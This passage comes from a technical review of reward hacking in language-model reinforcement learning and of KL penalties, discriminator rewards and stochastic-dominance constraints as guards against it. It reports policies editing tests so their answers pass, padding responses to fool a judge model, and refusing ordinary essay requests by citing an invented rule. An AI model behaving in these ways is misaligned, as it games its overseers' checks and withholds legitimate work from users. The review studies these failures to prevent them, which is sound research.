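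Their reference policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, fine-tuned on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They then ran reinforcement learning with β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the hacking rate was above 96% in all three cases.

The KL divergence is small partly because a hacked answer shares most of its tokens with an honest one. Both answers copy long stretches of the two files from the prompt. The trained and reference policies each give a copied token a probability near 1, so almost all of the divergence comes from the few tokens that alter the test. Damani and colleagues attribute the problem to KL working on tokens, while hacking is a property of the whole answer. But the token terms sum to the divergence over complete answers, so computing KL over complete answers would give the same small number.

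The reference was also closer to hacking from the start, because 10% of the demonstrations were hacks. If it hacked at that rate too, a policy that always hacks, in the same ways as the reference, diverges from it by only log 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty for this divergence is 0.023 points, while passing the test earns 1 point. Even if the reference had hacked once in a million attempts, the penalty would have been only 0.14 points.

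Damani and colleagues did not try stronger penalties. At β = 0.1, a policy that always used a hack with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference would lose about 1.4 points to the KL penalty, which is more than the hack adds in reward. If the reference already produced the hack 10% of the time, the policy would lose only 0.23 points, which is less than the hack adds.

In these runs, training also departed from the exact tilt. Since a hack and an honest solution both score 1, the tilt would have kept their ratio on each puzzle the same as in the reference. Training instead drove nearly everything toward hacking, probably because one edit to the test works on every puzzle, while each puzzle needs different arithmetic.

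### Matching finished outputs

Damani and colleagues had much more success with a discriminator trained to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's answers. In the puzzle task, its input is the two returned files, without the reasoning that precedes them. An answer that passes the test gets a reward of D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the demonstrations, and one that fails gets zero. With this reward, the hacking rate fell to 1%. The share of puzzles the model truly solved rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when they trained a model directly on the original test.

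The discriminator keeps learning during training, so it lowers the reward for anything the policy does too often. A perfect discriminator would set

D = ρ / (ρ + π),

where ρ is the output's probability under the demonstrations and π its probability under the policy. If 10% of the demonstrations hack and the policy always does, a hack earns 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. An honest solution, which this policy almost never produces, earns close to 1. The training curve fits this account: hacking began to spread around step 30 and then fell back to near zero. Matching the demonstrations perfectly would leave hacking at 10%, however, so the measured 1% is lower than the argument predicts.

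A discriminator can also impose a KL penalty on finished outputs. If the reward were log[D/(1 − D)] instead of D, its average under a perfect discriminator would equal the negative KL divergence of the policy's outputs from the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues rejected this reward because that average is never positive, so when only passing answers receive the reward, a policy could lower its average reward by passing more often. Using D itself keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

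The method's results depend on what the discriminator sees and how the two rewards are combined. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories and showed the discriminator the full text, the discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down. Showing it short descriptions of plot, character and style worked better. When they added the discriminator's score D to the test result instead of multiplying the two, puzzle solutions that hacked the tests still earned points for passing.

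On the story task, the reward was the win rate, meaning how often a language-model judge preferred the model's story to a human one. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced stories with an ominous tone more than half the time, compared with 10% for human writers. Stronger KL penalties kept the stories closer to human writing but limited the gain in win rate. Even with the strongest penalty, the stories were further from human writing than they were with the discriminator.

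### Two attempts to protect a judge

Many developers now use a language model judge to supply the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such judges remain when policies are trained on their scores. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

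When the judge gave its score without reasoning first, the policies' training scores climbed toward 9, while their gold scores eventually fell. Liu and colleagues repeated one of these runs, which used a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters and a judge with 14 billion, at KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every run ended in similar reward hacking. They report these results only as curves, so it is hard to tell whether the stronger penalties delayed the decline in gold scores.

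Their weights are not directly comparable with those in the puzzle experiment. The standard form of GRPO, which Liu and colleagues describe, divides the score differences within each group of answers by their spread. If all the answers to a prompt score nearly the same, the division magnifies small differences, while β stays fixed. Damani and colleagues left out this step.

The gold judge also had weaknesses. Training against judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies with very high gold scores, but one of these policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When prompted for an essay on good habits, it generated a refusal based on an invented rule against writing essays, followed by praise for that refusal. Liu and colleagues found this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected. The strategy also won about 90% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard,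 a public benchmark that another language model judges. A KL penalty might have penalized the strategy heavily, because the original Llama model would hardly ever generate such text, but Liu and colleagues tested penalties only with a judge that did not reason.

The best recent evidence for KL penalties comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In one version, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a small language model compared the response with the correct answer and graded it from 1 to 5. Without a KL penalty, the policies learned to get undeserved high scores from this model by filling their responses with brackets and made-up HTML tags.

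The table shows the percentage of test problems that each policy solved:

| | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, 0.5B policy | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B policy | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Rule-based check, 0.5B policy | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule-based check, 1.5B policy | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

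Without the KL penalty, the larger policy's performance collapsed; with it, performance rose by 18 points. The penalty improved the smaller policy's result by only 3.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. With the rule-based check, there was less to exploit, and the penalty mostly slowed learning. It lowered the smaller policy's result by 8 points and the larger one's by half a point. Only the smaller policy's results are averages over multiple runs, with three random seeds each.

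Gradient regularization, which Ackermann and colleagues propose, did better in every row. It penalizes the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy toward regions where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. The idea is that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the reward, while real improvements are broader. The method does not limit the policy's distance from the reference, so it provides none of the bounds that a KL limit does. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favor a broad exploit.

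They found that KL penalties also improved results with ordinary reward models. They trained policies of three sizes on a set of general instructions and measured how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred their answers to reference answers. The largest policy, with 3 billion parameters, started at 26.3%. It reached 44.2% without a penalty and 52.8% with one. The two smaller policies gained about 4 and 6 points from the penalty.

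Gao, Schulman and Hilton's measurements were different, so their result does not necessarily contradict this one. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength at each size and stopped each run early based on its win rate in training. Their figures show what a well-tuned penalty can add, which is probably more than a developer would gain by choosing the strength without a good measure of true value.

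### A penalty measured under a different prompt

Latif and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. It had given unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests. During training, they put a safety prompt before every request, telling the model to refuse harmful ones and help with the rest. They removed this prompt for the final test, because people who download an open model may not use one.

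One GRPO run used a KL penalty toward the original model with β = 0.04. After training, the unsafe rate without the safety prompt was 15.2%, which was within the margin of error of the rate before training. Correct answers on 200 mathematics problems fell from 186 to 176, mostly because the trained model more often failed to give a final answer in a readable form.

The penalty compared the two models only on requests that carried the safety prompt. Two models can respond almost identically with such a prompt and quite differently without it. Latif and colleagues point out that Pinsker's inequality, which turns a KL limit into a limit on changes in probability, applies only to the prompts on which the KL was measured. The low divergence in their training logs therefore does not limit how much the unsafe rate could change in plain chat.

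Even under the training prompt, the logged divergence would have put only a weak limit on how much the model's behavior could change. It stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but the responses averaged roughly 770 tokens, so the total could have been about 1.5 nats. With a divergence that large, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of an unsafe response to change by up to 85 percentage points. The logged figure was also approximate, because the sampling settings differed from those assumed in the KL calculation.

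This experiment does not show that the penalty caused the poor result, since Latif and colleagues did not report a matching run without it. They trained one model with one random seed. The experiment does illustrate a problem with the choice of reference, because the penalty pulled the policy toward the model whose behavior they wanted to correct.

### Forgetting during later training

Developers also want a model to keep what it learned in earlier rounds of training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how this forgetting relates to KL divergence. They trained five open models for safety, then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems without a KL penalty, using settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. The further a model moved from its earlier version, the lower it scored on both safety and helpfulness.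 Larger models lost less, but at around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed in all five.

This correlation does not show what a penalty would have achieved. More aggressive settings increase both divergence and forgetting, so limiting divergence would not necessarily limit forgetting. The divergences are also very large. At 0.3 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 60 nats, far above any level at which a KL limit usefully constrains rare harms.

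Sabbaghi and colleagues prefer to prepare the model in advance, since whoever fine-tunes it later may not use a penalty. During the safety training, their method considers every policy within a given KL divergence of the current one and maximizes the average reward of the worst of them. The worst such policy is again an exponential tilt, this time toward low scores, with weights exp(−r/λ). For small divergences ρ, the method therefore maximizes approximately

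average reward − √(2ρ) × standard deviation of the reward.

The second term is the bound σ√(2d) on how far an average can move within a KL limit of d. A model trained this way earns somewhat less reward on average, but its low-scoring responses are rarer or less bad. In one test, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then on programming. After both stages, the model trained with their method had 22% higher accuracy on mathematics than the one trained with ordinary GRPO.

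Latif and colleagues tested the effect of staying close to the starting model more directly, although they limited changes in its parameters rather than KL divergence. Alongside the GRPO run, they trained VibeThinker-3B with evolution strategies, a method that makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores them and moves the parameters toward the better ones. In one version, an anchor also pulled the parameters back toward their starting values at every step.

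The unsafe rate without the safety prompt fell from 15.4% to 9.9% with the anchor, but only to 13.8% without the anchor. The anchored model also kept its mathematical ability, solving 185 of the 200 problems. The benefit may have carried over to plain chat because an anchor on parameters does not depend on which prompts appear in training. The evidence is limited because each version had one training run, the same language model judged both training and testing, and Latif and colleagues had used the test prompts while developing the method.

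### How much divergence the data supports

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that the gold score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, then levels off and falls. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data.

In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. A fraction p of all responses would suit any given prompt. For a KL budget K, the gain in average true reward is then at most

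σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is still σ√(2d), and the other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of N normally distributed values exceeds their average by at most about σ√(2 log N). Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), more divergence cannot raise the limit on true reward, although it can still raise the trained reward.

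The useful budget therefore grows slowly, by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, for every tenfold increase in comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the most that Aouad and colleagues used, the budget is about 13 nats even if every response suits every prompt.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and much smaller reward models trained on its choices. The predicted curve fit the results with an R² of 97 to 99%. However, they optimized by best-of-n and by tilting, so the turning point may be different with reinforcement learning. A KL budget set this way is also chosen to maximize average reward, and 13 nats is nearly enough to make an event certain when its probability under the reference policy is one in a million.

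### Which recipes keep the penalty

Some of the best-known training recipes have dropped the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 left it out for tasks with rule-based rewards, to let the model move further from where it started. They also report that the Kimi team kept it in 2025 to stabilize training. According to Lambert's lecture, the team has since dropped it for Kimi K3.

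The penalty also takes computing power, because the frozen reference has to process every response. Latif and colleagues put this at about a fifth of the arithmetic in a GRPO run. Researchers often decide case by case whether to use the penalty. Damani and colleagues used no penalty in their main puzzle and bug-fixing runs, but they kept a weight of 0.001 for stories because their Llama models did not train stably without it.

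Dropping the penalty does not automatically make a model less safe. Latif and colleagues measured the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 on two safety benchmarks after each training stage. In all four comparisons, the unsafe rate rose during direct preference optimization, a method derived from the KL-penalized objective. It then fell in three of the four during reinforcement learning without the penalty. On one benchmark, for example, the Think version's rate rose from 8.9% to 12.2% during preference optimization, then fell to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The stages used different data, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of a penalty, but they suggest that the content of the training data and rewards can matter more than whether a penalty is present.

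Other developers keep the penalty but reset the reference. Every so often, they replace the frozen copy with the current policy and continue training. The original purpose was to stop the KL term from growing until it dominated the reward. If training reached the exact optimum each time, the first stage would multiply the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β), the second would do so again, and after i stages the result would be

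π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(i · r(y)/β).

This is the optimum for a single stage with a penalty of β/i, so ten stages at β = 0.1 allow as much movement as one stage at β = 0.01. The penalty in each stage is therefore a poor guide to the distance from the original model, which is the distance that matters if the original is the model the developers tested for safety.

Resets can still improve training. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often their summaries beat human-written ones. Resets raised this win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They raised it by 8 and 16 points for two other models and barely changed it for a fourth. Lowering β alone did not match resets, although according to the formula it should have. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets settles the policy in a flat region,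 where the reward model is more accurate. On the general instructions, however, resets did no better overall than a fixed reference.

### Failures that the penalty did and did not prevent

A KL penalty worked most clearly against the brackets and invented tags that earned undeserved rewards from the mathematics judge. The reference policy would almost never produce such text, so even a moderate penalty subtracted a lot from its reward. Tuned penalties also improved results with learned reward models, and penalties kept some training runs stable.

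KL penalties failed to stop the editing of tests in the number puzzle, where their weights were tiny and the reference policy had been trained on examples that included the same hack. Weights up to 0.1 also failed to protect a judge that scored without reasoning. Staying close to the reference under a safety prompt guaranteed nothing once the prompt was removed. A stronger constraint is not enough by itself, since even a hard KL budget allowed the Mixtral teacher to fall silent.

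A developer who knows of a particular exploit can calculate, as in the number puzzle, whether the penalty would exceed the reward gained from the exploit, but can often fix the reward instead. For unidentified exploits, the published experiments don't establish a penalty weight that is reliably strong enough.

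## How a dominance requirement is defined and trained

A dominance requirement needs a number for how good or bad each outcome is. For language models, researchers often get this number from a cost model, which works like a reward model but scores how harmful a response is. The simplest limit is on the average cost.

### A limit on the average

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness because the two often conflict. A complete answer to a question about committing a crime is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so a single overall preference mixes two judgments. Annotators labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model,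 and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model.

The safety labels give the cost model a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Training on these labels uses the same formula used to model annotators' choices between two responses, with the cost in place of the score gap. A cost of 0 therefore means annotators are equally likely to label a response harmful or safe, and a negative cost means the response is probably safe.

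Ideally, every response the policy could give would have a cost of 0 or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximize E_π[r(x, y)] subject to E_π[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

The limit on average cost, τ, was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the others. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, enforced the limit. Training maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost, and λ rises while the average cost is above τ and falls while it is below. In separate runs with λ fixed at one of seven values between 0.01 and 100, the highest and lowest values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate values improved both, but by less than the adjustable λ did.

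Over the three rounds, the share of responses that annotators labeled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Limiting the average can greatly reduce harm, but it doesn't control how the remaining harm is distributed.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call one form of this problem safety compensation. If a model's response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets an average limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

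The average can even fall while the worst outcomes become more common. Suppose that responses can cost −20 (very safe), 0 (borderline) or +50 (severely harmful):

| Cost | Reference policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1% | 90% |
| 0 | 98% | 0% |
| +50 | 1% | 10% |
| Average cost | 0.3 | −13 |

The learned policy would satisfy a limit as strict as τ = −10, yet it is ten times as likely as the reference to do severe harm. It would fail a dominance requirement because its probability of a cost above 0 is 10%, compared with 1% for the reference.

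*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the average is below its limit. This doesn't solve the problem, because the learned policy in the table could also pass that test.

Peng and colleagues instead count only costs above zero, replacing c with max(c, 0), so that very safe responses cannot make up for harmful ones. In the table, this average rises from 0.5 to 5. On one 7-billion-parameter model, their method raised the share of responses scored as safe by the cost model to 96%, compared with 91% for Safe RLHF. The shares were lower when rated by GPT-4, at 72% and 51%.

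The method can still replace frequent harms with rarer, more severe ones. If 10% of a policy's responses have a cost of 10, the average of max(c, 0) is 1. If instead 1.5% have a cost of 50, the average falls to 0.75.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method from Chittepu and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to train a language model for outcome dominance. It compares the learned policy's costs with the reference policy's costs at every quantile.

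Since lower costs are better, the learned policy dominates the reference if Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q. RAD measures total improvement by adding up the gaps in the learned policy's favor:

I(π) = ∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq.

It then maximizes the average reward, with the usual KL penalty, subject to I(π) ≥ κ, where κ is the amount of improvement the designer wants.

To estimate I(π), the training code samples responses from both policies, scores them with the cost model and sorts each policy's scores. Suppose the scores are −4, −1, 0, 3 and 12 for five responses from the reference policy, and −9, −6, −2, 1 and 15 for five from the learned policy. Pairing the scores in order and subtracting the learned policy's score from the reference's gives gaps of 5, 5, 2, 2 and −3. The negative gap counts as zero, so the estimate is 14/5, or 2.8.

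This calculation is awkward to optimize because the matching changes abruptly when two costs swap ranks. Chittepu and colleagues smooth it with optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another at the lowest total penalty. The penalty for moving probability from a learned-policy cost a to a reference cost b is max(b − a, 0). When the penalty is a convex function of the difference between two real numbers, matching sorted values minimizes the total penalty, a fact Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues had already used in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024). The lowest total penalty is therefore I(π).

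RAD adds a small term that favors spreading each match over several points, so the result changes smoothly as the costs change. Sinkhorn iteration finds the smoothed plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix until each has the right total.

The policy's parameters affect I(π) only through the quantiles, so the gradient has two parts: how I(π) responds to each quantile, and how each quantile responds to the parameters. In practice, every sampled response receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus:

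λ · Σ_i (gain in I(π) from lowering quantile i) · [1 if the response costs no more than quantile i, otherwise 0].

A low-cost response is below more of the quantiles and so receives more of these gains. As in Safe RLHF, λ adjusts automatically, rising while I(π) is below κ and falling once I(π) is above it.

The bonus uses an approximation that matters for rare harms. Computing the exact derivative of a quantile requires dividing by the density of costs at that point, but RAD omits this step because the density is unknown. The density is usually low in the tail, so dividing by it would make the derivative larger there. Omitting the division therefore weakens the pressure on the highest quantiles relative to the others.

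### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

I(π) weights every quantile equally, but many designers care more about the high-cost end of the distribution. RAD lets them multiply the gap at each quantile by a weight w(q), with the weights averaging 1.

The same weights define a measure of a policy's risk:

ρ_w(π) = ∫₀¹ w(q) · Q_π(q) dq.

When w never decreases as q rises, economists call ρ_w a spectral risk measure. Equal weights give the average cost. A weight of 20 on the top 5% of quantiles and zero on the rest gives the average cost of the worst 5% of responses, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the table above, CVaR is 10 for the reference and 50 for the learned policy. With these weights, the learned policy's weighted improvement is zero, so RAD's constraint would reject it. The weight can also rise gradually, as in w(q) = 2q.

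If the learned policy dominates the reference, it does at least as well on every spectral risk measure, because none of its cost quantiles is higher. The reverse does not hold. Suppose half the reference's responses have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 10, while every response of a new policy has a cost of 5. The new policy does at least as well on every spectral risk measure, since these measures never give the lower-cost half more weight than the higher-cost half. But it does not dominate the reference, because its lower quantiles are 5 and the reference's are 0.

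### What RAD's constraint enforces

The constraint sets a minimum for the gaps in the learned policy's favor, but no maximum for the reverse gaps, where the learned policy's costs are higher. For the two policies in the earlier table, the gaps are:

| Quantiles | Reference cost | Learned cost | Gap | Gap × share of quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1% | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% to 90% | 0 | −20 | +20 | +17.8 |
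| 90% to 99% | 0 | +50 | −50 | −4.5 |
| Highest 1% | +50 | +50 | 0 | 0 |

I(π) is 17.8. Chittepu and colleagues used κ = 10 in their experiments, so this policy would pass easily with equal weights, even though it makes severe harm ten times as likely as the reference does.

The fall in average cost equals the positive gaps minus the reverse gaps, here 17.8 − 4.5 = 13.3. Since reverse gaps can only reduce this fall, it is never larger than I(π). Any policy that lowers the average cost by κ therefore satisfies RAD's constraint with equal weights. This constraint is looser than a Safe RLHF limit that requires the same reduction in the average, and some policies that raise the average also satisfy it. For example, if the learned policy's responses cost −20 in 60% of cases and +50 in 40%, I(π) is 11.8, still above 10, but the average cost rises from 0.3 to 8.

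Tail weights make this failure less serious but do not remove it. Suppose the weights cover the worst 10% of cases, and the reference's responses have a cost of 0 in 90% of cases, 20 in 9% and 50 in 1%. A learned policy whose responses have a cost of 0 in 98% of cases and 50 in 2% has a weighted improvement of 16 and a weighted reverse gap of 3. The average cost of the worst 10% falls from 23 to 10, so the policy meets the constraint even though the most severe harm is now twice as likely.

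The training signal has the same weakness. A quantile at which the learned policy is worse than the reference adds nothing to I(π), even if it is lowered slightly. In the first example, without the smoothing, a response with a cost of −20 gets a bonus, while responses with costs of 0 and +50 both get none. The constraint therefore provides no training signal that favors a borderline response over a severely harmful one.

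Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a large I(π) does not by itself guarantee dominance. They prove that the constraint lowers the matching risk measure by at least κ minus the weighted reverse gaps, so the reduction is at least κ if the reverse gaps vanish. They say that in practice these gaps shrink during training and typically approach zero near convergence, which is plausible when training makes most kinds of response safer at once. But their tables report only the improvement minus the reverse gaps, so readers cannot check how small the reverse gaps became. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD as imposing a dominance constraint, which is accurate only if the reverse gaps vanish.

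A constraint that does enforce dominance limits the reverse gaps themselves:

∫₀¹ max(Q_π(q) − Q_ref(q), 0) dq = 0.

The integral is 4.5 in the first example, so the learned policy fails. A designer could estimate the integral with the same sorting and smoothing, and keep I(π) ≥ κ to require an improvement as well. The multiplier would then push the learned policy to improve at exactly the quantiles where it is worse.

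Real training would need a tolerance above zero, but it has to be tiny to protect against rare harms. If each response has a harm score of either 0 or 50, a tolerance of 0.1 lets the probability of a harmful response rise by up to 0.1/50, or 0.2 percentage points. That could raise a 1% probability to 1.2%, and a one-in-a-million probability to about 0.2%, which is roughly 2,000 times higher.

Other researchers have trained against violations of dominance, though for different purposes. Melnyk and colleagues penalize the quantiles at which one distribution falls short of another. They compare how much more likely the learned policy makes preferred and rejected responses than the reference does, so their method ranks the model's own probabilities rather than the harm its responses cause. *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*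 (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) uses the single worst gap between a new policy and the current one instead of summing the gaps. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose particular quantiles of a reward and specify how much each should improve.

### How RAD performed

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model served as both the starting point and the reference policy. They trained reward and cost models on data from *BeaverTails* (2023), which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference policy's average cost was about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 to match κ = 10. They trained every method with three random seeds.

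They compared seven choices of weights. In the table, "safe responses" is the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model scored as safe. For the last three columns, GPT-4o mini judged whether each variant's responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

| Method | Weight on quantile q | Safe responses | Wins | Ties | Losses |
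|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 55% | – | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | – | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, uniform | 1 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, value at risk | Concentrated around q = 0.9 | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 10 above q = 0.9, otherwise 0 | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 2q | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power | 3q² | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
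| RAD, exponential | Proportional to exp(3q) | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| RAD, Wang | Rises with q, by a formula from insurance pricing | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |

All the trained models were much safer than the reference. On HarmBench, the RAD variants beat it in 67 to 77% of comparisons, and Safe RLHF beat it in 68%. The differences among the trained models were smaller and less certain. The uniform and Wang variants each lost to Safe RLHF slightly more often than they won. Across seeds, the share of safe responses had a standard deviation of 5 points for the uniform variant and 10 for the value-at-risk variant.

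The best evidence for RAD comes from variants that emphasize the tail. The CVaR, power and exponential variants gave safe responses more often than Safe RLHF and won more HarmBench comparisons than they lost. These three and the Wang variant also each scored better than Safe RLHF on the risk measure that matched their weights. The CVaR variant had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, which is unsurprising because its weights ignore the lower 90% of quantiles.

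The extra caution made some variants less helpful. The reward model scored Safe RLHF's responses higher than those of the CVaR, value-at-risk and linear variants more than half the time. The other four variants were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

The uniform variant's similarity to Safe RLHF is consistent with the algebra, since its constraint is no stricter than the corresponding limit on average cost. The gains therefore seem to come from weighting the tail, but RAD and Safe RLHF used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and the cost model that scored the BeaverTails responses had also supplied the training signal.

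The experiment also does not establish that any variant dominated the reference. The rise in safe responses from 55% to 97% is a large improvement, but only at one threshold, a cost of zero. The most severe responses could still have become more common, and Chittepu and colleagues did not report their rate separately.

### Dominance from rankings alone

Unlike RAD, which needs a numerical cost for every response, stochastically dominant preference optimization (SDPO) needs only rankings. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) designed SDPO for users who disagree. Standard preference training usually fits one reward function to everyone, so the majority's preferences can override everyone else's.

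Suppose a user ranks a set of outputs from best to worst. Many reward functions fit the ranking, because it does not specify how much better one output is than the next. Under SDPO's definition, a new policy dominates the initial policy for that user if its average reward is at least as high under every reward function that fits. This is first-order dominance with outcomes ordered by the user's ranking, which means that for every k, the new policy must be at least as likely as the initial policy to produce one of the user's top k outputs.

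To satisfy all users at once, SDPO may move probability from one output to another only if every user ranks the second at least as high as the first. Suppose the initial policy produces A, B and C with equal probability. One user ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. SDPO can move C's probability to A or B, since both users rank C last. It cannot move probability from A to B, which would help the second user but hurt the first. If the two users' rankings were exact opposites, SDPO could not move any probability.

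SDPO samples a set of outputs from the initial policy and goes through the users in random order. For each user, it moves probability to that user's favorite output from outputs that every user ranks below it. This produces a target distribution over the sampled outputs, and reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to produce outputs with high target probabilities. By construction, the target dominates the starting distribution over those outputs for every user, but the trained policy may not match the target.

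SDPO's rule is sufficient for dominance but not necessary. For example, suppose one user ranks four outputs C, A, D, B from best to worst, and another ranks them C, B, D, A. Replacing an even mix of A and B with an even mix of C and D satisfies the definition for both users. The first user gets C in place of A and D in place of B, while the second gets C in place of B and D in place of A. The rule cannot produce this change, because each user ranks D below one of the original outputs.

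Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO in Point Bot, a simulation in which a robot moves across a flat space to a goal. Two simulated users preferred short paths, but one wanted the robot to avoid certain gray regions and the other did not mind if it crossed them. The initial policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both users' preferences.

Farajzadeh and colleagues compared SDPO with an idealized baseline, trained directly on a weighted combination of the users' true rewards, and with self-play preference optimization (SPO), which learned from comparisons between the policy's own paths. The table gives each method's gain in average reward, in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. For the pairing columns, they took 100 paths from the new policy and 100 from the initial one, and counted how many they could pair off so that the user preferred the new path in each pair. If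 they could pair all of them, the new policy dominated the initial one in that sample.

| | Gain, user 1 | Gain, user 2 | Gain, equal mix of both rewards | Paired, user 1 | Paired, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| SPO | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 | 100% | 41.0% |
| SDPO | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 100% | 98.8% |

Only SDPO improved the average reward for both users, and it came very close to dominance for each. It also kept a range of routes, some through the gray regions and some around them, while the policy trained on true rewards ended up with only one kind. SPO raised the combined reward much more, but it left the second user worse off than before training.

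The experiment used only two simulated users and one simple task, so it shows that the rule can work but not how well it would work for a language model with thousands of users. If even one user ranks two outputs in the opposite order from the others, SDPO can't move probability between them. As more users with different tastes are added, SDPO can therefore move less probability, and the policy stays closer to the one it started from.

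## What a dominance requirement misses

If a learned policy dominates its reference on some measure of value, outcomes at or below any given level of that measure are no more likely than under the reference. This holds even far out in the tail, where a small KL limit can let a disaster become thousands of times more likely. Training for dominance may not achieve dominance, however. RAD's constraint, for example, ignores quantiles at which the learned policy is worse.

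Dominance also permits large changes for the better, which a tight KL limit or ratio cap would forbid.

A dominance guarantee is only as good as the measure of value, the reference policy and the mix of prompts used to define it, and developers can check it only from samples.

### Harms that nobody measures

Dominance on one measure doesn't limit how much worse a policy can get on another. Suppose a developer scores a coding assistant by the share of tests its programs pass. A new version passes more tests, but 30% of its programs contain a security hole, compared with 1% before. If nobody checks for security holes, the new version dominates the old one. A KL limit restricts how much the probability of any event can change, whether or not anyone measures it. The smallest divergence that allows a rise from 1% to 30% is about 0.78 nats, so any tighter limit would have ruled out the new version.

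Training improves the qualities that the score measures, while those the score omits can stay neglected or get worse. This can happen even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, lists underinvestment in unmeasured qualities as one form of reward hacking.

Adding more measures helps, but testing each one separately can miss changes in how often faults occur together. Suppose half of the reference's answers are accurate but leak private information, and the other half are inaccurate but leak nothing. A new policy gives answers with neither fault half the time and answers with both faults the other half. Each fault is as common as before, so the new policy passes both tests, yet the chance of a response with both faults has risen from zero to 50%. A developer could count how often each combination occurs, but 20 pass-or-fail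 measures have more than a million combinations.

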